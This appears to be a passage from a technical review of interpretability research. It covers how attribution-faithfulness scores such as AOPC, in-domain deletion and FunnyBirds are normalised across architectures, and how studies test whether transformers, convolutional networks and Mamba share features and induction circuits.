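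They then used Kendall's coefficient to compare the rankings before and after normalisation. The coefficient is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order.

| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
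| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A coefficient of 0.43 means that normalisation reversed more than a quarter of the pairs of models. The rankings of methods within a model changed much less, as one would expect from the formula. Normalisation stretches and shifts every method's score on a given input in the same way, so the order of methods can change only when scores are averaged over inputs with different ranges. The model rankings for SNLI and AG-News give less reliable figures because each dataset had only three models to rank.

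This is convincing evidence that raw AOPC can't rank models. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had used it to compare models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency on their original scale, from −1 to 1, to study how removing attention layers affects explanations. Removing layers could change the range of scores a model can reach as well as the quality of its explanations.

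Large differences remained after normalisation. The best method, DecompX, had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the BERT model and 0.44 for the RoBERTa model, both trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that attribution methods assume features act independently and that this assumption suits the BERT model better, but they haven't tested this.

Normalisation also leaves missingness bias in place, because the limits come from the same altered inputs as the score. For most of the models, Edin and colleagues replaced removed words with a mask token, which the models had seen in training. GPT-2 has no mask token, so they used its end-of-text token instead. GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency were similar, perhaps because an end-of-text token in mid-sentence disrupts the model whichever word it replaces. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*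 (2026), an audit of six decision models, found that even mask tokens lowered comprehensiveness by taking the input outside the training distribution.

### Dividing by a random ranking

A cheaper correction compares an explanation with a random one for the same model. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, first divide the drop in probability by the drop when the whole input is blank. They then divide the result by the score of a random ranking, so values above 1 are better than chance. (They define sufficiency so that higher is better.)

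The four small models illustrate this correction. For the linear models, a random removal order gives an average AOPC of 0.625, because each step removes a quarter of the output in expectation.

| Model | Perfect explanation, raw | Random order, raw | Perfect explanation ÷ random | Random order after range normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First linear model | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Second linear model | 0.90 | 0.625 | 1.44 | 0.50 |
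| "Or" model | 0.60 | 0.417 | 1.44 | 0.33 |
| "And" model | 0.925 | 0.833 | 1.11 | 0.67 |

Dividing by the random score puts chance at 1 for every model, but the best possible score still varies from 1.11 to 1.44. Normalising by the range puts the best possible score at 1, but chance then varies from 0.33 to 0.67. A gap such as the one between 0.75 and 0.44 could therefore partly reflect how the two models combine words. Subtracting the random score and then dividing by the difference between the upper limit and the random score would put chance at 0 and the best possible score at 1 for every model.

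Zhao and Aletras compared two multilingual models with ten monolingual ones, on 15 tasks in five languages. The results went in opposite directions for the RoBERTa and BERT families. In French, a monolingual RoBERTa had higher comprehensiveness than its multilingual counterpart, XLM-R (1.51 versus 1.06), but a monolingual BERT had lower comprehensiveness than the multilingual BERT (1.06 versus 1.26).

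They trace much of this to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. XLM-R's tokenizer split 26.1% of English words into pieces, while the monolingual RoBERTa's split only 7.6%. When they gave XLM-R the French RoBERTa's tokenizer, its comprehensiveness with attention-based explanations rose from 1.09 to 1.39, closing about 63% of the gap to the French model. One possible reason is that removing the top 10% of tokens may delete only a fragment of an important word, leaving enough to identify it. A difference in scores between models can then come from how their tokenizers split words, and rescaling the scores would not correct it.

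Removing whole words from both models' inputs would be a simple remedy. In the audit of decision models, attributions for whole words stayed within 0.03 of those for word pieces, so using whole words may change the scores little.

The gap between multilingual and monolingual models almost disappeared under a "soft" version of the measures, which alters each token in proportion to its attribution instead of removing it. The largest remaining difference was 0.05. But *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that soft measures can reward a method just for giving higher scores on average, because more words are then kept. It proposes holding the expected number of kept words constant.

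### Comparing ranks instead of drops

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid the scale of the output altogether. Their in-domain single-deletion score works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the network on its usual images, with one randomly chosen patch out of 16 set to zero in half of them.
2. Delete each patch of a test image in turn and record how far the correct class's logit falls.
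3. Add up the attributions within each patch.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls, and average it over all test images.

Suppose deleting four patches lowers the logit by 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and their attributions are 5, 9, 1 and 0. The explanation swaps the top two, so the rank correlation is 0.8. Like any correlation, it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

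On this scale, an explanation that rates each feature by how far the output falls when that feature is deleted would score 1, and a random explanation would score 0 on average. This holds for every network except those in which deleting a single feature never changes the output. In the "or" model, for example, the output stays at 1 whichever feature is removed, so there is no ranking for an explanation to match.

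The fine-tuning addresses missingness bias by training the network on both kinds of input it receives at test time, complete images and images with a single patch missing, in the same proportions. Because the missing patch is random, its position gives no clue to the class, whereas a gap in the shape of a dog would. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a similar requirement in its definition of faithfulness, under which an attribution must predict the effects of interventions that the model was trained on.

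### Results across backbones

Hesse and colleagues tested 23 attribution methods on ImageNet. On a ResNet-50, the best general-purpose method was a version of integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. It scored 0.255. The built-in explanations of two networks designed to be explainable scored higher. B-cos, a modified ResNet-50, scored 0.314, and BagNet-33 scored 0.797.

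BagNet's lead is probably due largely to its design. It classifies small regions of the image separately and combines the results linearly, so the effect of deleting a patch is close to the sum of that patch's contributions. This is an advantage for anyone who wants a faithful map, but it means the score depends on how separately a network treats its patches as well as on how good the attribution method is.

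Among standard networks, most methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on ViT-B/16 than on either. Attention Rollout, which did well on the wafer maps, ranked in the middle of the methods on the ViT. Within the ResNet family, scores fell as depth increased from 18 to 152 layers, and most methods also scored lower when the layers were wider. Removing batch normalisation raised scores, and removing the remaining bias terms raised them further for almost all methods. Depth, batch normalisation and bias had the same effects in VGG networks.

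Size can't be the whole explanation, because VGG-16 has about five times as many weights as ResNet-50. A deeper network may do more to combine evidence from different patches, which would make separate patch scores a less accurate description of it.

Hesse and colleagues also found that more accurate networks tended to have less faithful explanations. After fine-tuning, VGG-16 classified 72.1% of images correctly, ResNet-50 76.9% and ViT-B/16 82.7%, the reverse of their order on the faithfulness score. Removing batch normalisation lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.8 points, and removing the biases as well lowered it by 3.6. The size of the trade-off varies. B-cos had more faithful explanations than the ResNet-50 and was 1.1 points less accurate, while BagNet was 8.5 points less accurate. The trend comes from about a dozen networks, most of them variants of ResNet, so it is better evidence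 about ResNets than about architectures in general.

### Whether fine-tuning changes the network

The score is measured on the fine-tuned network, so it may not describe the original, a problem that Jain and colleagues' retrained ResNet also had. Hesse and colleagues argue that their fine-tuning changes little. Accuracy on complete images changed by between −0.7 and +1.3 points, except in BagNet, where it rose by 4.2. The probability that ResNet-50 assigned to the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, whereas the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16 differed by 0.133 on average. Grad-CAM maps from before and after fine-tuning also differed much less than maps from the two architectures did, and a sample of channels in late layers still responded to similar images.

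These checks are reassuring for the two convolutional networks, but the comparisons of probabilities and maps didn't include the ViT. With the most damaging patch deleted from each image, fine-tuning raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 41.9% to 54.0% and the ViT's from 57.9% to 64.6%. Hesse and colleagues intended this kind of improvement, since it shows that the networks had learned to cope with missing patches. But it also means that fine-tuning changed the ResNet-50's response to deletion, which is what the test measures, more than it changed the ViT's.

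Fine-tuning changed the order of the methods too.

| Method on ResNet-50 | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, random baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Input times gradient | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM was clearly ahead before fine-tuning and slightly behind integrated gradients after it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89 across all methods. Someone who wants to explain the network as deployed could reasonably prefer the scores from before fine-tuning, while someone who wants to exclude the effect of the black square would prefer the scores from after it.

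A strong argument for fine-tuning is that the choice of fill then hardly matters. When Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned and tested with random noise or a blurred image instead of zeros, the rankings of the methods correlated with the original ranking at 0.99 and 0.96. The fill mattered a lot in Picard and colleagues' deletion tests, which used no fine-tuning.

### What ranks leave out

Ranks also discard the size of each effect. Suppose one patch of an image determines the class and the other 15 barely matter. An explanation that ranks this patch first and the others in random order scores only 0.18 on average. A misleading explanation that ranks it last but orders the other 15 correctly scores 0.65.

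Hesse and colleagues regard the use of ranks as a strength because the score can then improve only if the explanation orders the patches better, not because the network's outputs are on a different scale. Ranks address the problem of comparing models well, but they don't help with images like the one above. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* proposes a measure that uses both the order and the size of the attributions, and reports that it is four times as sensitive to changes in an attribution as existing measures. However, using sizes to compare networks again requires putting them on a common scale.

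Scores also depend on the number of patches. With 64 patches instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06. The order of the methods stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.90, but scores from studies that use different grids aren't comparable.

### Synthetic birds

An artificial dataset can avoid both the fill and the second network. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To remove a part, they rendered the bird again without it, which left no black square. They also removed random parts from half of the training images, so the networks they tested had learned from incomplete birds.

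The main measure is again the rank correlation between the attributions within each of the five parts and the drop in the logit when that part is missing. Hesse and colleagues rescale it so that 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
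| Input times gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

VGG-16 does better than ResNet-50 with every method, as it mostly did on ImageNet. The ViT did worse than ResNet-50 on ImageNet but does better than it here with three of the four methods. The two tests differ in the images, the shape of the removed regions and the training, so it is unclear which of these explains the change. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that explanations are less faithful for transformers than for convolutional networks.

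FunnyBirds can also score explanations that aren't heatmaps by converting each kind into a score for every part, but the conversion affects the result. ProtoPNet, which explains a decision by pointing to regions that resemble training examples, originally scored 0.24, far below chance. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found an error in the published code, and correcting it raised the score to 0.75. Replacing the rectangular boxes around the regions with the more precise maps they were drawn from raised it to 0.83.

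In a separate set of ProtoPNets that the researchers trained themselves, the ResNet-50 version scored 0.73 and the VGG-19 version only 0.48. Even the advantage of VGG networks over ResNets therefore depends on the kind of explanation.

### Choosing a correction

| Correction | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Division by original confidence | Differences in starting confidence | Differences in the scores a model can reach |
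| Normalisation by attainable range | Differences in the best and worst possible scores | Different chance levels, missingness bias and differences between tokenizers |
| Division by a random ranking | Different chance levels | Different best scores, missingness bias and differences between tokenizers |
| In-domain single deletion | The scale of the output and most of the missingness bias | Interactions between patches, and doubt about whether the original network behaves the same way |
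| FunnyBirds | The scale of the output, the fill and the need for a second network | Interactions between parts, and doubt about whether the results hold for photographs |

The choice of method depends on which differences between the models are likely to matter. For two language models with the same tokenizer and a mask token, normalising by the range deals with the largest known problem. A convolutional network and a vision transformer respond very differently to black patches, so in-domain deletion is more important for them than a common range. Ratios also become unstable when the denominator is small, as does Kousar and Zia's content share for blocks.

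*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that if different definitions of faithfulness rank the same explanations differently, the choice of definition partly decides which explanation ranks highest. The same is true when comparing architectures. Researchers could compute both a range-normalised score and a rank-based score on the same networks and images, since the two have different weaknesses. If the same network does best on both, the result is less likely to be due to how either score is scaled.

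## Testing whether two architectures use the same features

Explanations of two networks can get the same faithfulness score even when the networks rely on different evidence. Suppose one network recognises a cardinal by its crest and the other by its red wings. An explanation method that ranks the crest first for one and the wings first for the other gets a perfect score for both. To find out whether the networks use the same features, researchers have to test one network's features on the other.

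### Cross-testing

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, do this with the insertion test. They restore the pixels of a blurred image in the order that network A's attribution map ranks them, and record network B's confidence at each step. Because some networks are more confident than others, they rescale the area under B's curve:

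normalised score = (s − b) / (t − b)

Here, s is the area, t is B's average confidence on intact images, and b is its average confidence on fully blurred ones. If s is 0.62, t is 0.80, and b is 0.02, the score is 0.77. The score can exceed 1 if B is more confident about partly blurred images than about intact ones.

The table shows some of the results on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The distilled DeiT-S is a transformer trained partly to imitate a convolutional network.

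| Network tested | Map from ResNet-50 | Map from ConvNeXt-T | Map from Swin-T | Map from DeiT-S | Map from distilled DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.926 | 0.719 | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.844 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.821 | 0.947 | 0.796 | 0.783 | 0.824 |
| Swin-T | 0.818 | 0.749 | 0.943 | 0.788 | 0.835 |
| DeiT-S | 0.854 | 0.789 | 0.848 | 1.008 | 0.946 |
| Distilled DeiT-S | 0.873 | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.890 | 0.995 |

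Each network responds best to its own maps, which suggests that the networks partly use different features. ResNet-50's maps work fairly well on every other network, but ResNet-50 responds poorly to maps from ConvNeXt-T and the ordinary transformers. Jiang and colleagues infer that older convolutional networks rely on fewer features, most of which newer networks also use.

Another possible reason is that ResNet-50 performs poorly on half-blurred images. Training explains some of the gap, since a second ResNet-50, trained with modern data augmentation, scored 0.772 on ConvNeXt-T's maps and 0.790 on DeiT-S's, compared with 0.719 and 0.758 for the original.

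Distillation raised the score of DeiT-S's maps on ResNet-50 from 0.758 to 0.844. It also raised their scores on Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T by about half as much, so the maps became easier for other networks to use in general. The extra gain on ResNet-50 is the better evidence that distillation moved the transformer towards convolutional networks.

Cross-test scores also depend on the quality of the maps. When Jiang and colleagues filled the hidden pixels with zeros instead of a blur, ConvNeXt-T scored 0.709 on ResNet-50's maps and 0.683 on its own. A network can't share more features with another network than with itself, so ConvNeXt-T's maps must have ranked the pixels less well than ResNet-50's did.

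### Many parts together or any of several

Jiang and colleagues also studied how each network combines evidence. They divided every image into 49 patches and searched for minimal sufficient sets of patches. Such a set keeps at least 90% of the network's confidence when the rest of the image is blurred, and no smaller set within it does. They then deleted patches from each set and counted the subsets that still kept at least half of the original confidence.

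Jiang and colleagues call a network *compositional* if its confidence builds gradually as patches are added. Many subsets of a set of patches then keep the confidence high enough to count, whereas few do if the network needs every patch. They call a network *disjunctive* if any one of several small sets is enough for its prediction.

| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Surviving subsets per image |
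|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| Distilled DeiT-S | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

The ordinary transformers are compositional, while the modern ResNet-50 is more disjunctive. Distillation made DeiT-S much more like the ResNet, cutting its surviving subsets by 81%. The difference between DeiT-S with and without distillation persisted when Jiang and colleagues trained each version from three random seeds.

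Larger sets have more subsets. A set of eight patches has 162 smaller subsets that keep at least half of its patches, while a set of six has 41. This difference in size can't explain ConvNeXt-T's result, though, because its sets are smaller on average than ResNet-50's.

ConvNeXt-T is convolutional, so attention isn't what makes a network compositional. Jiang and colleagues found that normalisation matters more. They trained versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with smaller windows, then replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. The number of surviving subsets fell by 78% in both, to 673 and 943, while accuracy fell by only half a point. They attribute this to batch normalisation rescaling each channel separately, which lets a few strong channels dominate. But the distilled DeiT-S also has few surviving subsets, with no change to its normalisation, so training can have the same effect.

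The fill affects these results too. Replacing the blur with zeros reduced Swin-T's surviving subsets from 7,268 to 1,374, still about six times ResNet-50's 234. It also reversed the order of the set sizes, with Swin-T needing 7.0 patches and ResNet-50 needing 7.7. Swin-T was therefore more compositional with either fill, but it needed more patches than ResNet-50 only with the blur.

### Overlap between sufficient regions

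Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object to the 90% threshold. If a network gives its top class a probability of 0.40 on the full image, a set of patches that gives that class 0.36 counts as sufficient, even if another class now gets 0.50. They instead require the top class to stay the same, and look for the smallest set of pixels that achieves this when all other pixels are set to zero.

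The comparison covered 15 networks from five families. On average, EVA Giant, a vision transformer with about a billion weights, needed 5.4% of the image, while the convolutional Inception V4 needed 23%. The regions that different networks needed also overlapped little. Among the best networks from each family, every pair had an average Dice overlap (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas) between 0.14 and 0.30.

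This low overlap is weaker evidence of different features than it looks. Two regions that cover 5.4% and 23% of an image can't have a Dice overlap above 0.38, even if one lies entirely inside the other. An image can also contain several sufficient regions, and Kelly and colleagues compare only the top-ranked one. If two networks can each recognise a dog from either ear, the search may return the left ear for one and the right ear for the other. The overlap would then be zero, even though both networks would do well in a cross-test.

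The region sizes are hard to attribute to architecture because the networks also differ in number of weights and pretraining data. As Kelly and colleagues point out, a network may also need a large region because it handles mostly blank images badly.

### Whether attributions transfer

Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023) ran a similar test in *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, using accuracy as the measure. They turned attribution maps from a ViT and from EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network, into masks and gave the masked images to two smaller EfficientNets. They made the masks with two methods, Grad-CAM and Soundness Saliency. The latter searches for a mask that keeps the network's prediction confidence high when other images fill the hidden parts.

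| Input | Accuracy of EfficientNet-B6 | Accuracy of EfficientNet-B5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| Soundness Saliency mask from EfficientNet-B7 | 73.6% | 73.8% |
| Soundness Saliency mask from ViT | 71.9% | 73.1% |
| Grad-CAM mask from EfficientNet-B7 | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Grad-CAM mask from ViT | 44.2% | 43.5% |

With Soundness Saliency, masks from the transformer (ViT) worked almost as well as masks from the larger EfficientNet. Kadir and colleagues conclude that architectures trained on the same data learn shared features. With Grad-CAM, switching to the ViT's masks lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 points. But these masks also lowered the ViT's own accuracy from 89.9% to 58.6%, so they were poor explanations even of the ViT, and their failure to transfer is weak evidence against shared features.

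The main weakness is that the study has no control with random masks of the same size. A mask that hides very little will transfer between any two networks. The study also didn't test masks from a convolutional network on the transformer, so it covers only one direction.

### Matching features inside two language models

Networks that respond to the same input regions may still represent them differently. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared internal features in Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M. The two models have similar sizes, use the same tokenizer and learned from the same collection of text. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 latents on the residual path after every layer of each model, then ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia latent i, they found the most similar Mamba latent:

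ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, uⱼ)

where vᵢ is the activity of Pythia's latent i across the tokens and uⱼ is the activity of Mamba's latent j.

The average best correlation was 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match above 0.95. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also matched Pythia with a copy trained from another random seed, which gave an average of 0.76, and matched two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model, which gave 0.81. Most of the shortfall from 1 therefore appears even when the language model is identical, and changing the architecture lowers the correlation by only 0.02 more than changing the seed does. Individual neurons, by contrast, showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

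Matched latents also tended to lie at the same relative depth. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, and a latent in Pythia's layer l usually had its best match near Mamba's layer 2l. The results were similar for RWKV, another recurrent architecture.

### How much similarity the matching creates

Taking the best of many candidates always raises the score, but luck can't explain an average of 0.74. Mamba has about 590,000 latents across its layers. If their activity were unrelated to Pythia's and roughly bell-shaped, the best correlation over a million tokens would be only about 0.005. (Coincidences are likelier for latents that are active on very few tokens.)

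Mamba has an advantage in the comparison with the retrained Pythia because it has 24 autoencoders to search and Pythia has 12, which gives each latent twice as many chances of a good match. The advantage is limited because neighbouring layers hold similar features, but it could still hide part of a gap as small as 0.02.

A more serious concern is that features may match only because both models read the same tokens. Wang and colleagues found that the best-matched pairs were mostly simple latents that respond to a single token, such as an opening bracket. Any two models could have such latents, however differently they process the tokens. Matches for more complex latents mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Running the same test on untrained models would show how much of the similarity comes from the tokens alone.

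Best-match scores also allow many latents to share one partner. If Pythia has three latents for the word "the" and Mamba has one, all three can match it perfectly. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) compares autoencoders more strictly, allowing each latent at most one partner. Latents in pairs above a similarity threshold count as shared, and the rest count as orphans. Two of Pythia's three "the" latents would then be orphans unless they matched other Mamba latents. The paper compares the directions that the latents write, which wouldn't work between Pythia and Mamba because their activations have unrelated coordinates, but researchers could apply the same one-to-one rule to correlations.

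A matching method can produce near-total agreement between two architectures. For example, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* that 99.98% of latents in Mamba-130M align with latents in Pythia-70M. They measured similarity by the Jaccard index, the number of tokens on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The best matches ranged from 0.23 to 0.41, and they set the threshold for "aligned" at 0.35 after seeing this range.

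Even the best match is therefore modest. If two latents are each active on 1,000 tokens, an index of 0.41 means that they share about 580. Latents that are active often can also reach the threshold by chance. If two unrelated latents are active on fractions p and q of the tokens, their expected index is

pq / (p + q − pq)

which is 0.35 when both fractions are 0.52. A Pythia latent that is always active would reach 0.35 with any Mamba latent active on 35% of tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no random baseline, and that Pythia's larger dictionary (32,768 latents against 12,288) may inflate the agreement. It is also odd that no pair scored above 0.41, since single-token latents should match almost perfectly, as they did for Wang and colleagues. The 99.98% is weak evidence that the models share features.

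Differences in feature counts can be hard to interpret even when the dictionaries are the same size. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) used autoencoders of the same size on a Mamba and a transformer trained on market data. It found 115 latents selective for market conditions in the Mamba and 20 in the transformer, but neither model could classify those conditions better than chance when tested against an independent label. The paper reports the difference as descriptive and doesn't claim that either architecture is better.

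None of these methods shows that the two models use a matched feature in the same way. To test that, researchers could ablate both latents of a matched pair and check whether the same next-token predictions change.

### Induction in a transformer and in Mamba

Wang and colleagues used interventions to compare the circuit for *induction* across architectures. In induction, a model predicts that token B will follow token A because B followed A earlier in the text. Given "cat 7 dog 4 cat", it should predict "7".

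A transformer typically does this with two attention heads. The first copies information about "cat" to the position of "7". At the second "cat", the other head attends to the position carrying that information and copies "7" to the output.

Mamba has no attention heads, but each layer moves information between tokens in two steps. A short convolution first combines each token with the three before it, and the result then updates the layer's state:

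c_t = SiLU(conv(x_t, x_{t−1}, x_{t−2}, x_{t−3})),  h_t = update(h_{t−1}, c_t)

where SiLU is a nonlinear function similar to ReLU. Wang and colleagues replaced values in this calculation with values from a prompt in which A or B was different, and measured how far the logit of B fell. Replacing the state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered it by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the distance between the two As. No other layer's state lowered it by more than 2.2.

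They then replaced values at single positions within layer 17. The table gives the change in B's logit when the two As are eight tokens apart.

| Value replaced | At A | At B | At the token after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the convolution, from a prompt with a different A | −8.3 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Before the convolution, from a prompt with a different B | 0.0 | −9.1 | +0.3 |
| After the convolution, from a prompt with a different B | 0.0 | 0.0 | −9.7 |

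Before the convolution, information about each token is at that token's position. The convolution brings A and B together at the token after B, where the layer writes them into its state. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "off by one". In the example, Mamba stores the pair "cat 7" when it processes "dog".

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found the same shift in a larger Mamba, with 370 million weights, when it completed sentences with the right name. Layer 39 received most of the information about each name one token late. To find out whether an earlier layer had caused the delay, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ablated the four parts of layer 39's convolution separately. Ablating the part that reads the previous token had the large effect, so layer 39 itself makes the shift. Neither team knows why Mamba does this.

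### When the same position misleads

Mamba and the transformer both pair each token with the one before it, store the pair and look it up later, but ablating a single position can make their methods look different. Suppose an experimenter ablates the input to Mamba's state update and the input to the transformer's second head, both at "7". The transformer can no longer predict "7", while Mamba is unaffected. Ablating at "dog" instead would reverse the results. The experimenter therefore has to test several positions and intervene on both sides of the convolution before concluding that the methods differ.

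Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small models on lists of keys and values, such as "A 2 C 3", followed by a key whose value the model must recall. They corrupted the relevant key in the list, then restored the original activations at one position at the start of the second layer. The table shows the average probability of the right answer in the widest models.

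| Condition | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Intact list | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Corrupted key | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Restored at the value | 100.0% | 5.4% |
| Restored at the final key | 4.3% | 90.3% |

By this test, the transformer stores the key at its value, as induction requires, and Mamba doesn't. But when Arora and colleagues restored the output of the convolution inside Mamba's layers, they found that Mamba does link keys to values. In one trained Mamba, the convolution carried the key to its value. In nine others, it carried the key one token further, to the next key in the list, which matches the off-by-one pattern.

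The shift doesn't seem to be a necessary part of Mamba's design. Mamba still learned the task when Arora and colleagues shortened the convolution to two tokens, too short to reach from the next key back to the original one. It failed when the convolution covered only one token. Even without the convolution, Mamba learned a harder task in which keys and values needn't be adjacent. It did so using two layers, much as a transformer does.

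Wang and colleagues emphasise that the two architectures run the same algorithm, while Arora and colleagues emphasise that similar accuracy can hide different mechanisms. Both are right, at different levels of detail. The models share the pairing and lookup steps, but they differ in which component forms the pair, where they store it and how many layers they need.

Ablations can also exaggerate differences when the removed parts have no counterpart in the other model. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ablated parts of the activations linked to factual knowledge in Mamba-130M and GPT-2 small. Perplexity rose by between 46% and 475% for all nine kinds of fact in Mamba, but fell for seven of the nine in GPT-2. They suggest that Mamba stores facts in relatively few, overlapping parts. However, they selected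 the parts of Mamba that were sensitive to its step size, which controls how strongly each token updates the state, and GPT-2 has no such step size. In one Mamba layer, 668 of the 768 parts met this criterion. The greater damage in Mamba may therefore reflect a larger ablation rather than a different way of storing facts.
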